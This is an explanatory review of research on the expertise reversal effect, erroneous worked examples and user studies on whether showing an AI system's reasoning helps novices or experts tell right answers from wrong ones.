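Critics also complain that theorists can use cognitive load to explain any result after the fact. They can blame extraneous load when a format lowers scores, but call the extra effort germane load, the useful kind, when a demanding format raises them. De Jong (2009), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, criticised the use of germane load for this reason.

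Cognitive load theorists have since given up some of this flexibility. In *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory*, Kirschner, Sweller and colleagues (2018) no longer count germane load as a separate source of load, so theorists can't use it to explain away results that don't fit the theory. The theory also makes predictions that could prove false. Oksa and colleagues hypothesised that experts would cross-check the notes, find the annotated speech harder and understand it less well. If the experts had scored lower but rated the annotated speech as easier, that would have been evidence against the cognitive load explanation and for active processing.

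This reply is good but incomplete, because whether a step causes intrinsic or extraneous load still depends on what the learner knows, and researchers often have only a rough idea of that. Kalyuga even allows that intrinsic load effectively becomes extraneous when there is too much of it for a novice. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing what people know and stating which steps they expect to be unnecessary before looking at the scores, since deciding afterwards that experts must have found a page redundant doesn't explain very much.

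### What happens if experts can ignore the guidance?

Cross-checking is probably the best explanation for the harm when guidance is mixed in with the material, as it was in the Shakespeare experiments. Kalyuga often says that harm is especially likely when experts can't avoid reading what they don't need. If he is right, most of the harm should disappear when experts can easily skip the guidance.

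Alexander Yeung and colleagues came close to testing this in 1998 by giving readers definitions of unfamiliar words, either directly above the words or in a glossary at the end. Fifth-grade pupils understood the text better with the definitions above the words, while university students did better with the glossary. Both versions contained the same definitions, so the university students' difficulty came from where the definitions were placed. Kalyuga lists three such comparisons, and the more knowledgeable readers did better with the glossary in all of them, with effect sizes of 0.53 to 0.79. The samples were small, with 17 to 57 of these readers in each comparison.

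The Shakespeare experiments don't show whether making the notes optional would prevent the harm. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller describe one group as having the notes in footnotes, which would have been a useful comparison, but that group had no notes on the lines. Oksa and colleagues recommend optional notes for readers between novice and expert, but warn that this depends on readers judging their own understanding accurately, since a reader can follow the literal meaning of a line and miss a second meaning. Skipping also takes a little effort, because readers often have to start a note to find out whether they need it.

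If guidance harms experts mainly by reducing their active processing, a skip button may not be enough. Experts may still read an explanation they could skip because reading is easier than thinking, and they would lose the practice without feeling any strain. It would be better to hide the explanation until they have tried to work things out themselves.

The motivational account also supports showing guidance after an attempt, but for a different reason. Experts who have just got a problem wrong want to know why and are much less likely to find the solution boring, while those who got it right can skip it.

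## What would the effect predict about judging AI answers, and does the inference hold?

If the expertise reversal effect carries over from teaching to AI, displayed reasoning should make novices better at judging AI answers and make experts worse at it. This prediction depends on five premises:

1. Step-by-step guidance helps novices and harms more knowledgeable people when they are learning.
2. It has the same effect on judgements that people make while they can see the guidance.
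3. Displayed reasoning resembles the guidance in teaching experiments, which was correct.
4. When experts compare the reasoning with what they know, the effort gets in the way of their task.
5. Experts read the reasoning even when they don't need it.

The first premise is true on average, although few experiments clearly show harm to experts and hardly any involved working professionals. The other four premises are less certain because judging an answer differs from learning a subject.

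### From learning to judging

Teaching experiments usually remove the guidance before the test, because the researchers want to know what people have learned. Someone judging an AI answer still has the reasoning on the screen, and can judge the answer well without remembering the reasoning the next day.

AI help can improve people's decisions without helping them learn. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. People who saw an AI recommendation with an explanation chose better than people without AI help, but learned no more. Those who saw only the explanation both chose better and learned. The simulated AI's recommendations were always correct, so the experiments can't show whether people would have caught its mistakes.

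Kalyuga, Rikers and Paas (2012) make the best case for the second premise in *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance*, where they argue that reversals occur in performance as well as in learning. In medicine, students sometimes recall more of a specific case than experienced practitioners do. In sport, novices perform well when they concentrate on their technique, while experts do worse. The researchers conclude that in each field some mechanism disrupts experts while helping less experienced people.

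Research on attention in sport shows how large such a reversal can be. In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002) had ten novice and ten experienced soccer players, all right-footed, dribble a ball around six cones. In one condition, the players had to keep track of which side of the foot was touching the ball. In the other, they listened for a particular word in a recording, which drew their attention away from their feet.

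| Average time in seconds | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, right foot | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Experienced players, right foot | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Novices, left foot | 9.30 | 10.47 |
| Experienced players, left foot | 7.01 | 8.21 |

When players used their right foot, attending to technique slowed the experienced ones by almost two seconds and seems to have helped the novices a little. It helped both groups when they used their left foot. So attending to technique harmed only a skill that the players had practised until it needed no attention.

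Judging an AI answer is probably more often like left-footed dribbling. A doctor may recognise a common rash at a glance but has to think through an unusual combination of symptoms. The players also received no guidance, only an instruction on where to focus. The medical example differs from evaluating an answer too, since a doctor can forget the details of a case and still diagnose it correctly. The 2012 review makes it plausible that reversals can happen during a task, but not that they happen when experts accept or reject an answer.

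Whether the harm carries over also depends on what causes it. If comparing guidance with existing knowledge fills an expert's working memory, the expert's judgement should suffer too, although an evaluator with time can reread the difficult parts. If experts learn less because guidance spares them some useful thinking, their judgement of a correct answer needn't suffer. They would judge a wrong answer less well if they stopped thinking, but teaching experiments don't normally include wrong answers.

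### When the steps may be wrong

When guidance substitutes for a novice's missing schemas, it directs their attention and determines what they do next, which Kalyuga calls an executive role. A novice can safely rely on a good textbook in this way, but if they rely on AI reasoning, their judgment of the argument will be guided by the argument itself.

Someone who thinks that the coat's successive discounts of 20 and 10 per cent simply add up will reject the correct answer, 28 per cent, and correct reasoning could show them their mistake. But if the AI answers 30 per cent and explains that both discounts apply to the same coat, the explanation will probably confirm what they already believed. We should therefore expect novices to accept more right answers and more wrong ones when they see reasoning they can follow but can't check.

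Seeing the steps behind a wrong answer may help experts, because it gives them more places to notice a mistake. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), a user study of explanations for an AI classifier, cites earlier research that supports both this prediction and the expertise reversal effect's. Some explanations may slow experts down on familiar material, and extra information might help novices catch up. But experts also seem to be sensitive to a system's errors on material they know well.

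How much experts gain depends on whether wrong answers come with visibly wrong steps. Palod and colleagues cite research that found only a loose correlation between wrong steps and wrong answers, so an expert who relies on spotting faulty steps will reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones.

The third premise is closest to true when the AI is nearly always right. But then an evaluator could accept every answer without reading the reasoning and seldom be wrong, so the reasoning could do little to improve their judgments.

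### Cross-checking as the task itself

Cross-checking seems to have distracted the Shakespeare professionals, but it is an evaluator's task. Cognitive load theory allows for this difference, because Kalyuga defines extraneous load as effort that goes into activities irrelevant to the learner's goals. Checking an answer's steps is relevant if the goal is to find out whether the answer is right.

Kalyuga also mentions Richard Mayer's point that a learner's existing knowledge can conflict with the information in a lesson. Reconciling the two is mostly a nuisance when the source is a correct textbook, but when an expert is reading an AI answer, the conflict may be the first sign of an error.

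The experts in teaching experiments also knew most of what was in the guidance, whereas an expert evaluator may not know the answer yet. Suppose an AI system says that 8,633 is not a prime number. A mathematician who tests the primes in order has to try 24 of them to find a divisor. If the reasoning includes the line 89 × 97 = 8,633, the mathematician can check the claim with one multiplication. The line isn't redundant for them, because it contains something they didn't know.

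Some cross-checking is still a waste. An expert who sees at once that 28 per cent is correct gains nothing from reading the AI's false starts. If the expert used a different method from the AI, they may also check whether the two methods agree, much as experts do with a textbook solution. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for questions the expert finds easy. But experts should judge those answers well with or without the reasoning, so reading it will probably slow them down more than it reduces their accuracy.

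### Leaving the reasoning unread

Unnecessary guidance should harm experts less if they can skip it, and chatbot users often can. An expert who already knows the answer can compare it with the AI's and skip the reasoning. This works badly for people who wrongly think they know the answer. Evaluators, unlike students reading a textbook, also have a reason to keep reading, because a later line may contain a mistake.

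Skipping could also produce a result that looks like the expertise reversal effect. If novices read the reasoning and benefit while experts ignore it, there may be a significant interaction in which only the novices' results change. That is a partial reversal by definition, even though the reasoning hasn't harmed the experts. Researchers could check for skipping by recording who opened the reasoning, or by making it optional for some participants and unavoidable for others.

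The expertise reversal effect therefore doesn't imply that displayed reasoning will harm expert evaluators. The inference that it will is most convincing for someone like an engineer who has to approve hundreds of routine calculations in a shift, has a quick method for checking them and can't hide the AI's steps. It is much less convincing when the question is difficult and the AI often gets such questions wrong. Experts might still do worse with the reasoning in either case, but showing that would require direct evidence.

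### Measuring how well people judge

Three numbers determine how often an evaluator is right. The AI's own accuracy, p, is the share of its answers that are correct. The correct acceptance rate, H, is the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts, and the false acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. Then

evaluator accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F).

The first part of the sum is the right answers that the evaluator accepts, and the second is the wrong answers that they reject.

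A hypothetical novice accepts 70 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones when no reasoning is shown, and 95 per cent of right answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones when it is. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the novice's accuracy when no reasoning is shown is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.68, or 68 per cent. The other figures follow in the same way.

| Novice's accuracy | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
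|---|---|---|
| AI right 90% of the time | 68% | 87.5% |
| AI right 50% of the time | 60% | 57.5% |

The novice behaves the same way in both rows, and only the quality of the AI differs. With these acceptance rates, displayed reasoning raises the novice's accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 55 per cent of the time.

Even after the rise to 87.5 per cent, the novice does worse than someone who accepts every answer unread, who would be right 90 per cent of the time. Whether the reasoning helps also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For every 100 answers from the better AI, reasoning leads the novice to accept 22.5 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones. The novice is therefore worse off with the reasoning if accepting a wrong answer does more than 7.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it easily could with drug doses.

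Accuracy also mixes up discrimination with the general readiness to accept. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes the standard way of separating them. Applied to AI answers, the idea is that every answer strikes an evaluator as more or less convincing. Right answers are more convincing on average, but there is a lot of overlap, so the evaluator has to choose a threshold and accept whatever exceeds it. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average right answer and the average wrong answer, in standard deviations:

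d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0.

Wixted compares two people who say whether they have seen faces before. One correctly recognises 84 per cent of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16 per cent of the new ones. The other's figures are 98 and 50 per cent. With equal numbers of old and new faces, the first person is right 84 per cent of the time and the second 74 per cent. Both have a d′ of about 2, and their accuracy differs because the second person is much readier to say yes.

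In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) apply the same theory to people who receive AI advice, and calculate the threshold as c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]. A lower c means that people are readier to say "yes". In the experiment, "yes" meant that a word puzzle contained a certain theme, but the formula also works when "yes" means that the AI is right.

For the novice in the example, reasoning raises d′ from 0.52 to 0.80 and lowers c from −0.26 to −1.24. The novice becomes somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones and far more willing to accept both. d′ rises even though the gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 20 points to 15, because the novice now accepts five-sixths of the right answers they would have rejected before, but only three-fifths of the wrong answers they would have rejected. However, their threshold for accepting an answer is now so low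 that, when half the AI's answers are wrong, they make more mistakes than before.

The calculation assumes that both kinds of answers follow bell curves with equal spread, which may not be true. It also fails if someone accepts all the right answers or none of the wrong ones, because z is then infinite. This happens easily in short experiments. In the study by Palod and colleagues, each participant judged only four wrong answers, so one person's false acceptance rate could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. It is therefore safest to look at H and F as well as d′.

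Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of an expert's judgement. Suppose displayed reasoning makes an expert more critical, so that they accept 90 per cent of right answers instead of 95, and 10 per cent of wrong answers instead of 30.

| Change in accuracy with reasoning | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI right 90% of the time | +19.5 points | −2.5 points |
| AI right 50% of the time | −2.5 points | +7.5 points |

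With the better AI, the accuracy figures look like an expertise reversal, and with the worse one they look like the opposite. But in both rows, discrimination improves by 0.28 for the novice and 0.39 for the expert. Researchers who report only accuracy could find support for either prediction by changing the mix of right and wrong answers. Accuracy is still the right measure for someone deciding whether to show a particular AI system's reasoning, as long as they know roughly how often that system is right.

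### Four rival predictions

The predictions below concern how much discrimination changes when people see the reasoning as well as the answer. A fair test would give novices and experts the same answers and randomly decide who sees the reasoning.

| Prediction | Novices | People in between | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Improve | Change little | Get worse |
| Opposite pattern | Get worse or stay the same | Improve a little | Improve |
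| Middle peak | Change little | Improve most | Change little |
| No interaction | Change by some amount | Change by the same amount | Change by the same amount |

A full reversal would require displayed reasoning to raise d′ significantly among novices and lower it significantly among experts. If experts only took longer, or rejected more answers without getting worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, that would not be a reversal in discrimination, although the reasoning might still be a nuisance to them.

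If only experts can use the reasoning to find errors, we should expect the opposite pattern. The clearest evidence would be a significant interaction in which seeing the reasoning leads experts to accept fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones, while novices accept more of both without any rise in their d′.

Displayed reasoning would help people with intermediate knowledge most if using it takes some knowledge but people who know enough no longer need it. Palod and colleagues similarly argue that people who can verify an AI answer themselves don't need an explanation, and that those who lack the basics find every explanation equally hard to understand. An "expert" facing a question at the edge of their field may belong in the middle group, like the soccer players using their left feet.

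Testing this prediction requires participants at three or more levels of knowledge. Suppose reasoning raises d′ by 0.4 in the middle group and has no effect in the other two. Comparing the lowest group with the middle one would seem to show the opposite of expertise reversal, because only the more knowledgeable people improved. Comparing the middle group with the highest would seem to show a partial reversal. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they drew the line between novices and experts in different places.

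If expertise and displayed reasoning don't interact, reasoning changes everyone's discrimination by about the same amount, which may be zero. Experts could still be much better judges than novices, with or without the reasoning. Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about their task discriminated better but did not use a different threshold, and concluded that experts are just as susceptible as novices to bias from AI recommendations. However, their participants were lay people, and finding no link between knowledge and threshold doesn't show that recommendations shift everyone's threshold equally.

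To support this prediction, researchers would need to estimate the interaction precisely and find it close to zero. A nonsignificant result isn't enough, especially from a small study. With equal groups, the margin of error for the difference between novices' and experts' gains is twice as wide as the margin for the average gain, so measuring the difference as precisely as the average takes about four times as many people.

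## What happens when a worked solution contains an error?

Teachers sometimes deliberately give students a worked solution with at least one incorrect step, which researchers call an erroneous worked example. Experiments with these examples are the closest education research comes to studying AI reasoning that may be wrong. A few found that learners with more knowledge benefit from erroneous examples, while beginners do better with correct ones. Others found no such difference. In these experiments, the students usually knew that there was a mistake.

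### Marked and unmarked mistakes

An erroneous example about the discounted coat might go like this. The coat costs 100 pounds, the first cut brings it down to 80, and the second takes off another 10, so the total discount is 30 per cent. If the mistake is unmarked, students have to find it themselves. If the second cut is printed in red, they only have to work out why it is wrong. Many lessons also ask students to explain the mistake. *Learning from errors?*, a study of Chinese medical students learning statistics, counts hints and the correct solution as part of the format.

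One argument for using wrong solutions comes from cascade theory, which holds that people learn by getting stuck and thinking their way out. *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* (Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues, 2022) explains that students can simply trust a correct step but have to think harder to see why a wrong one is wrong.

Spotting the error should be difficult for beginners. To notice that the second cut is worth 8 pounds, not 10, a student has to work out the right step and compare it with the printed one. Someone who knows percentages well can do this almost at a glance, but a beginner may be unable to work out the right step and may learn the mistake instead.

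Wesenberg and colleagues therefore treat an erroneous example as less guided than a correct one, because the reader has to supply at least one step. On this view, the expertise reversal effect predicts that novices will learn more from correct examples and more knowledgeable learners will learn more when some examples are wrong.

### Do learners need to know more?

Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl tested the effect of errors in worked solutions in 2007, using probability problems. Wesenberg and colleagues report that students with little prior knowledge learned more when all the solutions were correct, while those with more knowledge learned more when half of them were wrong. The interaction was significant, but that alone doesn't establish a full reversal.

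In *Do Novices and Advanced Students benefit from Erroneous Examples differently?*, Chen, Mitrovic and Mathews (2016) report that the advanced learners' gain in the same research was on far transfer, meaning problems quite unlike the ones they had studied. Novices did significantly better when the errors were highlighted, but highlighting made no difference to advanced learners.

The highlighting result matters most for AI. A textbook author who puts a mistake in a solution can also mark it for beginners, but an evaluator has to find the mistakes in an AI system's reasoning before anyone can mark them.

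Later studies give this pattern only limited support. In *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples* (2021), Beege, Schneider and colleagues had 128 students study code with simple errors, complex errors, both or neither. Wesenberg and colleagues report that the errors improved the test results of students with more knowledge and made no difference to the others. In a 2014 study of fractions, the least knowledgeable quarter of sixth-graders learned more from correct examples and the most knowledgeable quarter learned more from incorrect ones, but the interaction between prior knowledge and example type was not significant across the whole sample.

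In a 2016 algebra study, only students with less knowledge gained from incorrect examples, the opposite of the predicted pattern. However, its comparison group combined students who had correct examples with students who only solved problems. Three more studies found no interaction. Of the seven studies that Wesenberg and colleagues discuss, only two found a significant interaction in the predicted direction.

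Some of the null results may come from weak methods. Two of the three studies split their students at the middle score, which makes a real interaction harder to detect, and in some samples the students may all have known about the same amount. These explanations are reasonable, but they don't make the null results evidence for an interaction.

Chen, Mitrovic and Mathews's experiment suggests that novices can learn to find mistakes if they get enough help. University students used a tutoring program to practise SQL, a language for querying databases. All the students alternated between examples and problems, but for one group, half the examples contained mistakes that they had to find and fix. The program checked their corrections. Two questions on the final test asked students to correct a faulty query, a task closer to judging an AI answer than most classroom tests are.

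| Average score on correcting faulty queries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, correct examples only (6) | 42% | 57% |
| Novices, some erroneous examples (6) | 39% | 88% |
| Advanced students, correct examples only (9) | 78% | 97% |
| Advanced students, some erroneous examples (5) | 67% | 100% |

The novices who had practised on mistakes improved significantly and the other novices didn't, but each group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that the groups differed. Of the 64 students who started, 38 never finished the final test. The advanced students in both groups did so well that the test could hardly have shown a difference between the groups.

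### The average benefit is small

The largest summary of this research is Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*. It combines 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or problem solving. On average, students learned slightly more from the erroneous examples (g = 0.136, where g is a measure similar to d). On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is a gain of about 2 points. A randomly chosen student who had studied erroneous examples would outscore one from the comparison group about 54 per cent of the time.

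The abstract reports no result for prior knowledge, and the small average effect could combine a gain for some learners with a loss for others. The abstract also reports that erroneous examples worked better when students were asked to explain the error or were given an explanation.

Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer reviewed 40 studies in the same year and also concluded that the benefit depends on prompts and feedback, as well as on task difficulty and the learner's prior knowledge, according to *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary the University of Maine at Presque Isle wrote for its lecturers. However, *Worked examples with errors* reports a case where prompts for self-explanation hindered people who were learning the diagnostic skills that teachers need.

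In *To err is human to explain and correct is divine*, with more than 100 students in each group, those who worked through interactive erroneous examples did better on a delayed test than those who solved problems. This is good evidence that studying mistakes can be worthwhile, but because the comparison was with problem solving, it doesn't show that a wrong solution teaches more than a correct one.

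### Which should come first?

Wesenberg and colleagues tested whether beginners should see the correct or the erroneous example first. They taught 83 university students three shortcuts from Vedic mathematics, a system of rapid calculation that almost none of them had heard of. For example, to multiply 61 by 26, a student multiplies the left-hand digits (6 × 2 = 12) and the right-hand digits (1 × 6 = 6), then multiplies the digits diagonally and adds the products (6 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 38). Carrying the 3 from 38 to the 12 gives 1,586. One of the planted mistakes was to leave out a diagonal product. In this example, omitting 1 × 2 gives 36 instead of 38 and an answer of 1,566, which looks just as plausible.

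The order made no significant difference to how much students learned. Those who saw the erroneous example first found the material harder, rating it 34.0 on average on a scale from 6 to 42, compared with 31.1 for the others. In two of the three lessons, students who gave higher ratings also scored lower on the final test. The researchers take this as support for the expertise reversal effect, but the evidence is weak. Struggling students will naturally say that the material is hard, so the ratings don't show that cognitive load caused the low scores. The experiment also included no experts, so it couldn't show a reversal.

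Headings told the students which example was correct and which was erroneous, and they spent an average of 100 seconds on the correct one and 60 on the erroneous one. The researchers suggest that some students may have largely ignored the wrong solutions. This is sensible for a beginner, but it requires a label showing which solutions are wrong, and AI answers don't have one.

### When nobody says there is a mistake

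Students in most of these experiments know that the solution contains a mistake and can keep looking until they find something, but an evaluator has to decide when to stop without knowing whether there is a mistake to find.

When a novice finds no error in a worked solution, that is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose an AI system is right 90 per cent of the time, and a novice can spot the mistake in one wrong answer out of five. Even if the novice never objects to a right answer, finding no mistake raises the chance that the answer is right only from 90 to 92 per cent, though a novice who has read every line carefully may feel much more confident than that. For an expert who spots four mistakes out of five, the chance rises to 98 per cent.

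*Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the evaluator's situation. In the study, 16 students at a selective Shanghai high school thought aloud while examining three flawed solutions, all based on standard school mathematics. Eight of the students had excellent mathematics results, including six prizewinners in a national competition, and the other eight were average for the school.

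The first solution was a "proof" that 5 is greater than 16. It multiplied together two true inequalities, which isn't always valid when some of the numbers are negative. For example, −6 is greater than −7 and 2 is greater than 1, but −12 is not greater than −7. All eight of the stronger students found the error, but only two of the average students did, even though everyone could see that the conclusion was false.

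For the other two solutions, students had to judge whether the argument was correct. The stronger students were right in all 16 judgments and the average students in 10 of 16. With so few people, the difference on either solution alone isn't statistically significant. The session began with an explanation of the study's aims, so the students probably expected mistakes. And because no solution was correct, a student who rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The results are therefore evidence about the false acceptance rate but not the correct acceptance rate.

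The recordings show how the average students went wrong. One checked a solution line by line and said it felt strange. He rechecked the arithmetic, found nothing wrong with it and accepted the solution after nearly six minutes. The arithmetic was correct, but two steps relied on conditions that could not both hold. Another, who missed all three errors, said that after reading a wrong solution for a while she would start to think it was right and would use it next time.

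University students can have the same trouble. Luo and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which 13 undergraduates judged a faulty proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Only six thought it was wrong, and two of those six could give a good reason.

The mistakes in classroom experiments are also easier to learn from than many AI mistakes, because researchers usually choose a common misconception and leave the rest of the solution clear. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found much more varied errors in AI feedback on statistics exams. Some were obvious, as when the feedback on a question about cats and dogs mentioned birds and fishes. Others were convincing but wrong or incomplete explanations of statistical concepts. The researchers expect the convincing errors to do more lasting harm because students may absorb them without noticing, but the study didn't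 measure this.

### Which prediction do erroneous examples support?

When the AI's reasoning is wrong, these studies suggest the opposite of the reversal pattern. Several found that less knowledgeable learners struggled with mistakes that nobody had pointed out, while more knowledgeable ones coped with them or even benefited. Educational researchers still count such results as support for the expertise reversal effect, because they regard a wrong solution as a form of reduced guidance. The effect therefore implies that novices are the people least suited to reading faulty AI reasoning, so it doesn't show that they will benefit from whatever reasoning an AI system displays.

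The case that novices will be misled is stronger than the case that experts will be helped. None of these experiments compared experts who saw a wrong answer along with its reasoning to experts who saw only the answer, so they don't show whether experts benefit from seeing the steps.

The Shanghai recordings suggest that some experts may not need the steps. One of the stronger students skipped the supplied solution, worked out the answer himself and saw that it didn't match the one supplied. He then read the solution to find the error. The whole task took him 75 seconds. He would probably have rejected the answer just as confidently if it had come without any reasoning.

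## Does displayed reasoning help people who lack the knowledge to check it?

Displayed reasoning usually doesn't help people who lack the knowledge to check it. In experiments with students and members of the public, it has mostly made people more willing to accept an AI system's answers, whether right or wrong. Their judgement improved most clearly on logic questions, where they could compare the reasoning with a text in front of them.

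Displayed reasoning can help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, or it can just make them more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. It can also make them more confident without improving their decisions.

Most of these studies didn't test what participants already knew. A student may be a novice at pricing cars but able to check school arithmetic, so a result depends on both who took part and how easy the task was to check.

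### When people can check every step

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people recruited in university classes to find mistakes in solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5. Each participant worked on school arithmetic, short logic puzzles or factual questions that came with the passages needed to answer them. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats they were comparing, which left 27 of 140. They then planted one mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions. Participants had to pick out the faulty step or say there was none.

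| Format | Planted mistakes located | False alarms on correct solutions | Willingness to rely on it (1 to 5) | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 | 6% |
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 | 22% |
| Plain steps, with a vote among several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 | 26% |
| Subproblems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 | 22% |
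| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 | 14% |

With plain steps, participants found the most mistakes and raised the fewest false alarms, so they were better at telling incorrect solutions from correct ones, not just more likely to object. With subproblems, they found nearly as many mistakes but objected to a fifth of the correct solutions. If each located mistake counts as a rejection, d′, which measures this ability to tell them apart, is about 3.1 for plain steps, 2.1 for subproblems and 1.1 for a plan followed by a solution.

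Participants' preferences didn't match their performance. The plan format got the most votes overall. Sixteen people said the plan made them most confident in their decisions, 15 said the subproblems did, and 4 said plain steps did.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Each person judged only one solution per format, and the false alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 per cent would correspond to 2 in 26 and 5 in 24. The gap between plain steps and plans in mistakes located is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers also planted mistakes in the factual questions only for subproblems and templates, so the formats weren't tested on quite the same material.

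More importantly, these participants could check what they read. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and the arithmetic was at primary school level. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with a mistake and some without, so they could notice when two versions disagreed. The experiment therefore shows which formats are easiest to check for people with the knowledge to do so. It can't show how much the steps help compared with a bare answer, because a bare answer has no steps in which to locate a mistake.

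Even easy steps can be hard to check in a block of text. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 participants each reviewed ten solutions to similar arithmetic problems, drawn from a pool in which nine out of ten contained a mistake. People who read ordinary text were right 73.5 per cent of the time. Those who could click through the same reasoning as a diagram were right 85.6 per cent of the time and took about seven seconds less per question. Two other interactive formats fell in between. Most readers would probably score below the 95.5 per cent that Lim and colleagues report for plain steps if they saw only a single version of each solution.

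### Better judgement or more acceptance?

Three experiments compared reasoning with a bare answer and reported separately what people did with right and wrong answers.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars whether asking prices were reasonable. None were professional dealers or appraisers. Each judged 16 listings, and the AI was right about 75 per cent of them.

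In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict. The verdicts were right half the time. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research, and they could all open the two documents the AI had used.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 80 university students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered six of them correctly.

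| Task | Right answers accepted, answer only | Right answers accepted, with reasoning | Wrong answers caught, answer only | Wrong answers caught, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car prices | 67.8% | 71.9% | 43.8% | 40.0% |
| Factual claims | 72.8% | 76.1% | 64.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT questions | 62.5% | 89.2% | 27.5% | 47.5% |

In the car and fact-checking studies, people who saw reasoning accepted about 4 percentage points more of the right answers and about 4 points more of the wrong ones. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed, with a d′ of about 0.3 in both car groups and about 1.0 in both fact-checking groups. The fact-checking differences were not statistically significant. In the car study, explanations significantly raised accuracy across the whole experiment, but mainly because people accepted more advice from an AI that was usually right. Even the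 most accurate group scored only 66.9 per cent, while someone who accepted every answer unread would have scored 75. Palod and colleagues similarly found that reasoning raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike when people had no way to check them.

Mishra and colleagues also split the AI's advice into parts. Some participants saw one verdict based on the car's photographs and another based on its specifications, as well as the overall verdict. When the two agreed, participants caught only 25.0 per cent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5 per cent among people who saw only the overall verdict. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was no more accurate when the two verdicts agreed, but participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation. Seeing the verdicts disagree should have warned participants, but it didn't help them catch more mistakes.

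On LSAT questions, by contrast, students who saw the AI's reasoning accepted more right answers and caught more wrong ones than students who saw only the answer. Their accuracy was 72.5 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent for the answer-only group. The AI was right 60 per cent of the time, so students could not have reached 72.5 per cent just by accepting more of its answers.

A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A student who can't find the flaw in an argument on their own may still recognise it when somebody points it out, and can reread the question to make sure. A car buyer who reads that a price is fair for the mileage has nothing comparable to check. The evidence is limited, though, because each group had 20 students and each student had only four wrong answers to catch. Students who saw the reasoning still failed to correct more than half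 of the AI's mistakes.

### Evidence that people can open

A fluent explanation can make people's judgments less accurate when they have little else to rely on. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), users checked factual claims with or without help from ChatGPT. When its explanation was wrong, they judged 35 per cent of claims correctly, compared with 49 per cent for people without help on the same kind of claims and 54 per cent for people who saw retrieved passages instead of an explanation. Users spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with correct ones. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted a source, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

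These figures show that novices can do worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. They cover only ChatGPT's wrong explanations, so they can't be used to judge whether it helped or hurt overall.

In the newer fact-checking study, explanations did much less harm, perhaps because the evidence was one click away. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least some of it. However, explanations reduced the share who opened all the documents from 83 per cent to between 55 and 57 per cent. Participants' discrimination didn't suffer, so the explanations may have served as adequate summaries. One participant mentioned spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations.

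Warren and colleagues gave every group the documents, so their experiment can't prove that access to evidence protected anyone. Supplying the documents also made checking unusually convenient. In earlier studies they cite, only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on the AI's links to outside sources, and evidence won't do much to stop a wrong explanation from persuading people who never open it.

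### More confidence, but no more accuracy

Cohen and colleagues ran another experiment that separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles that involved finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer after each step. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time.

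| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
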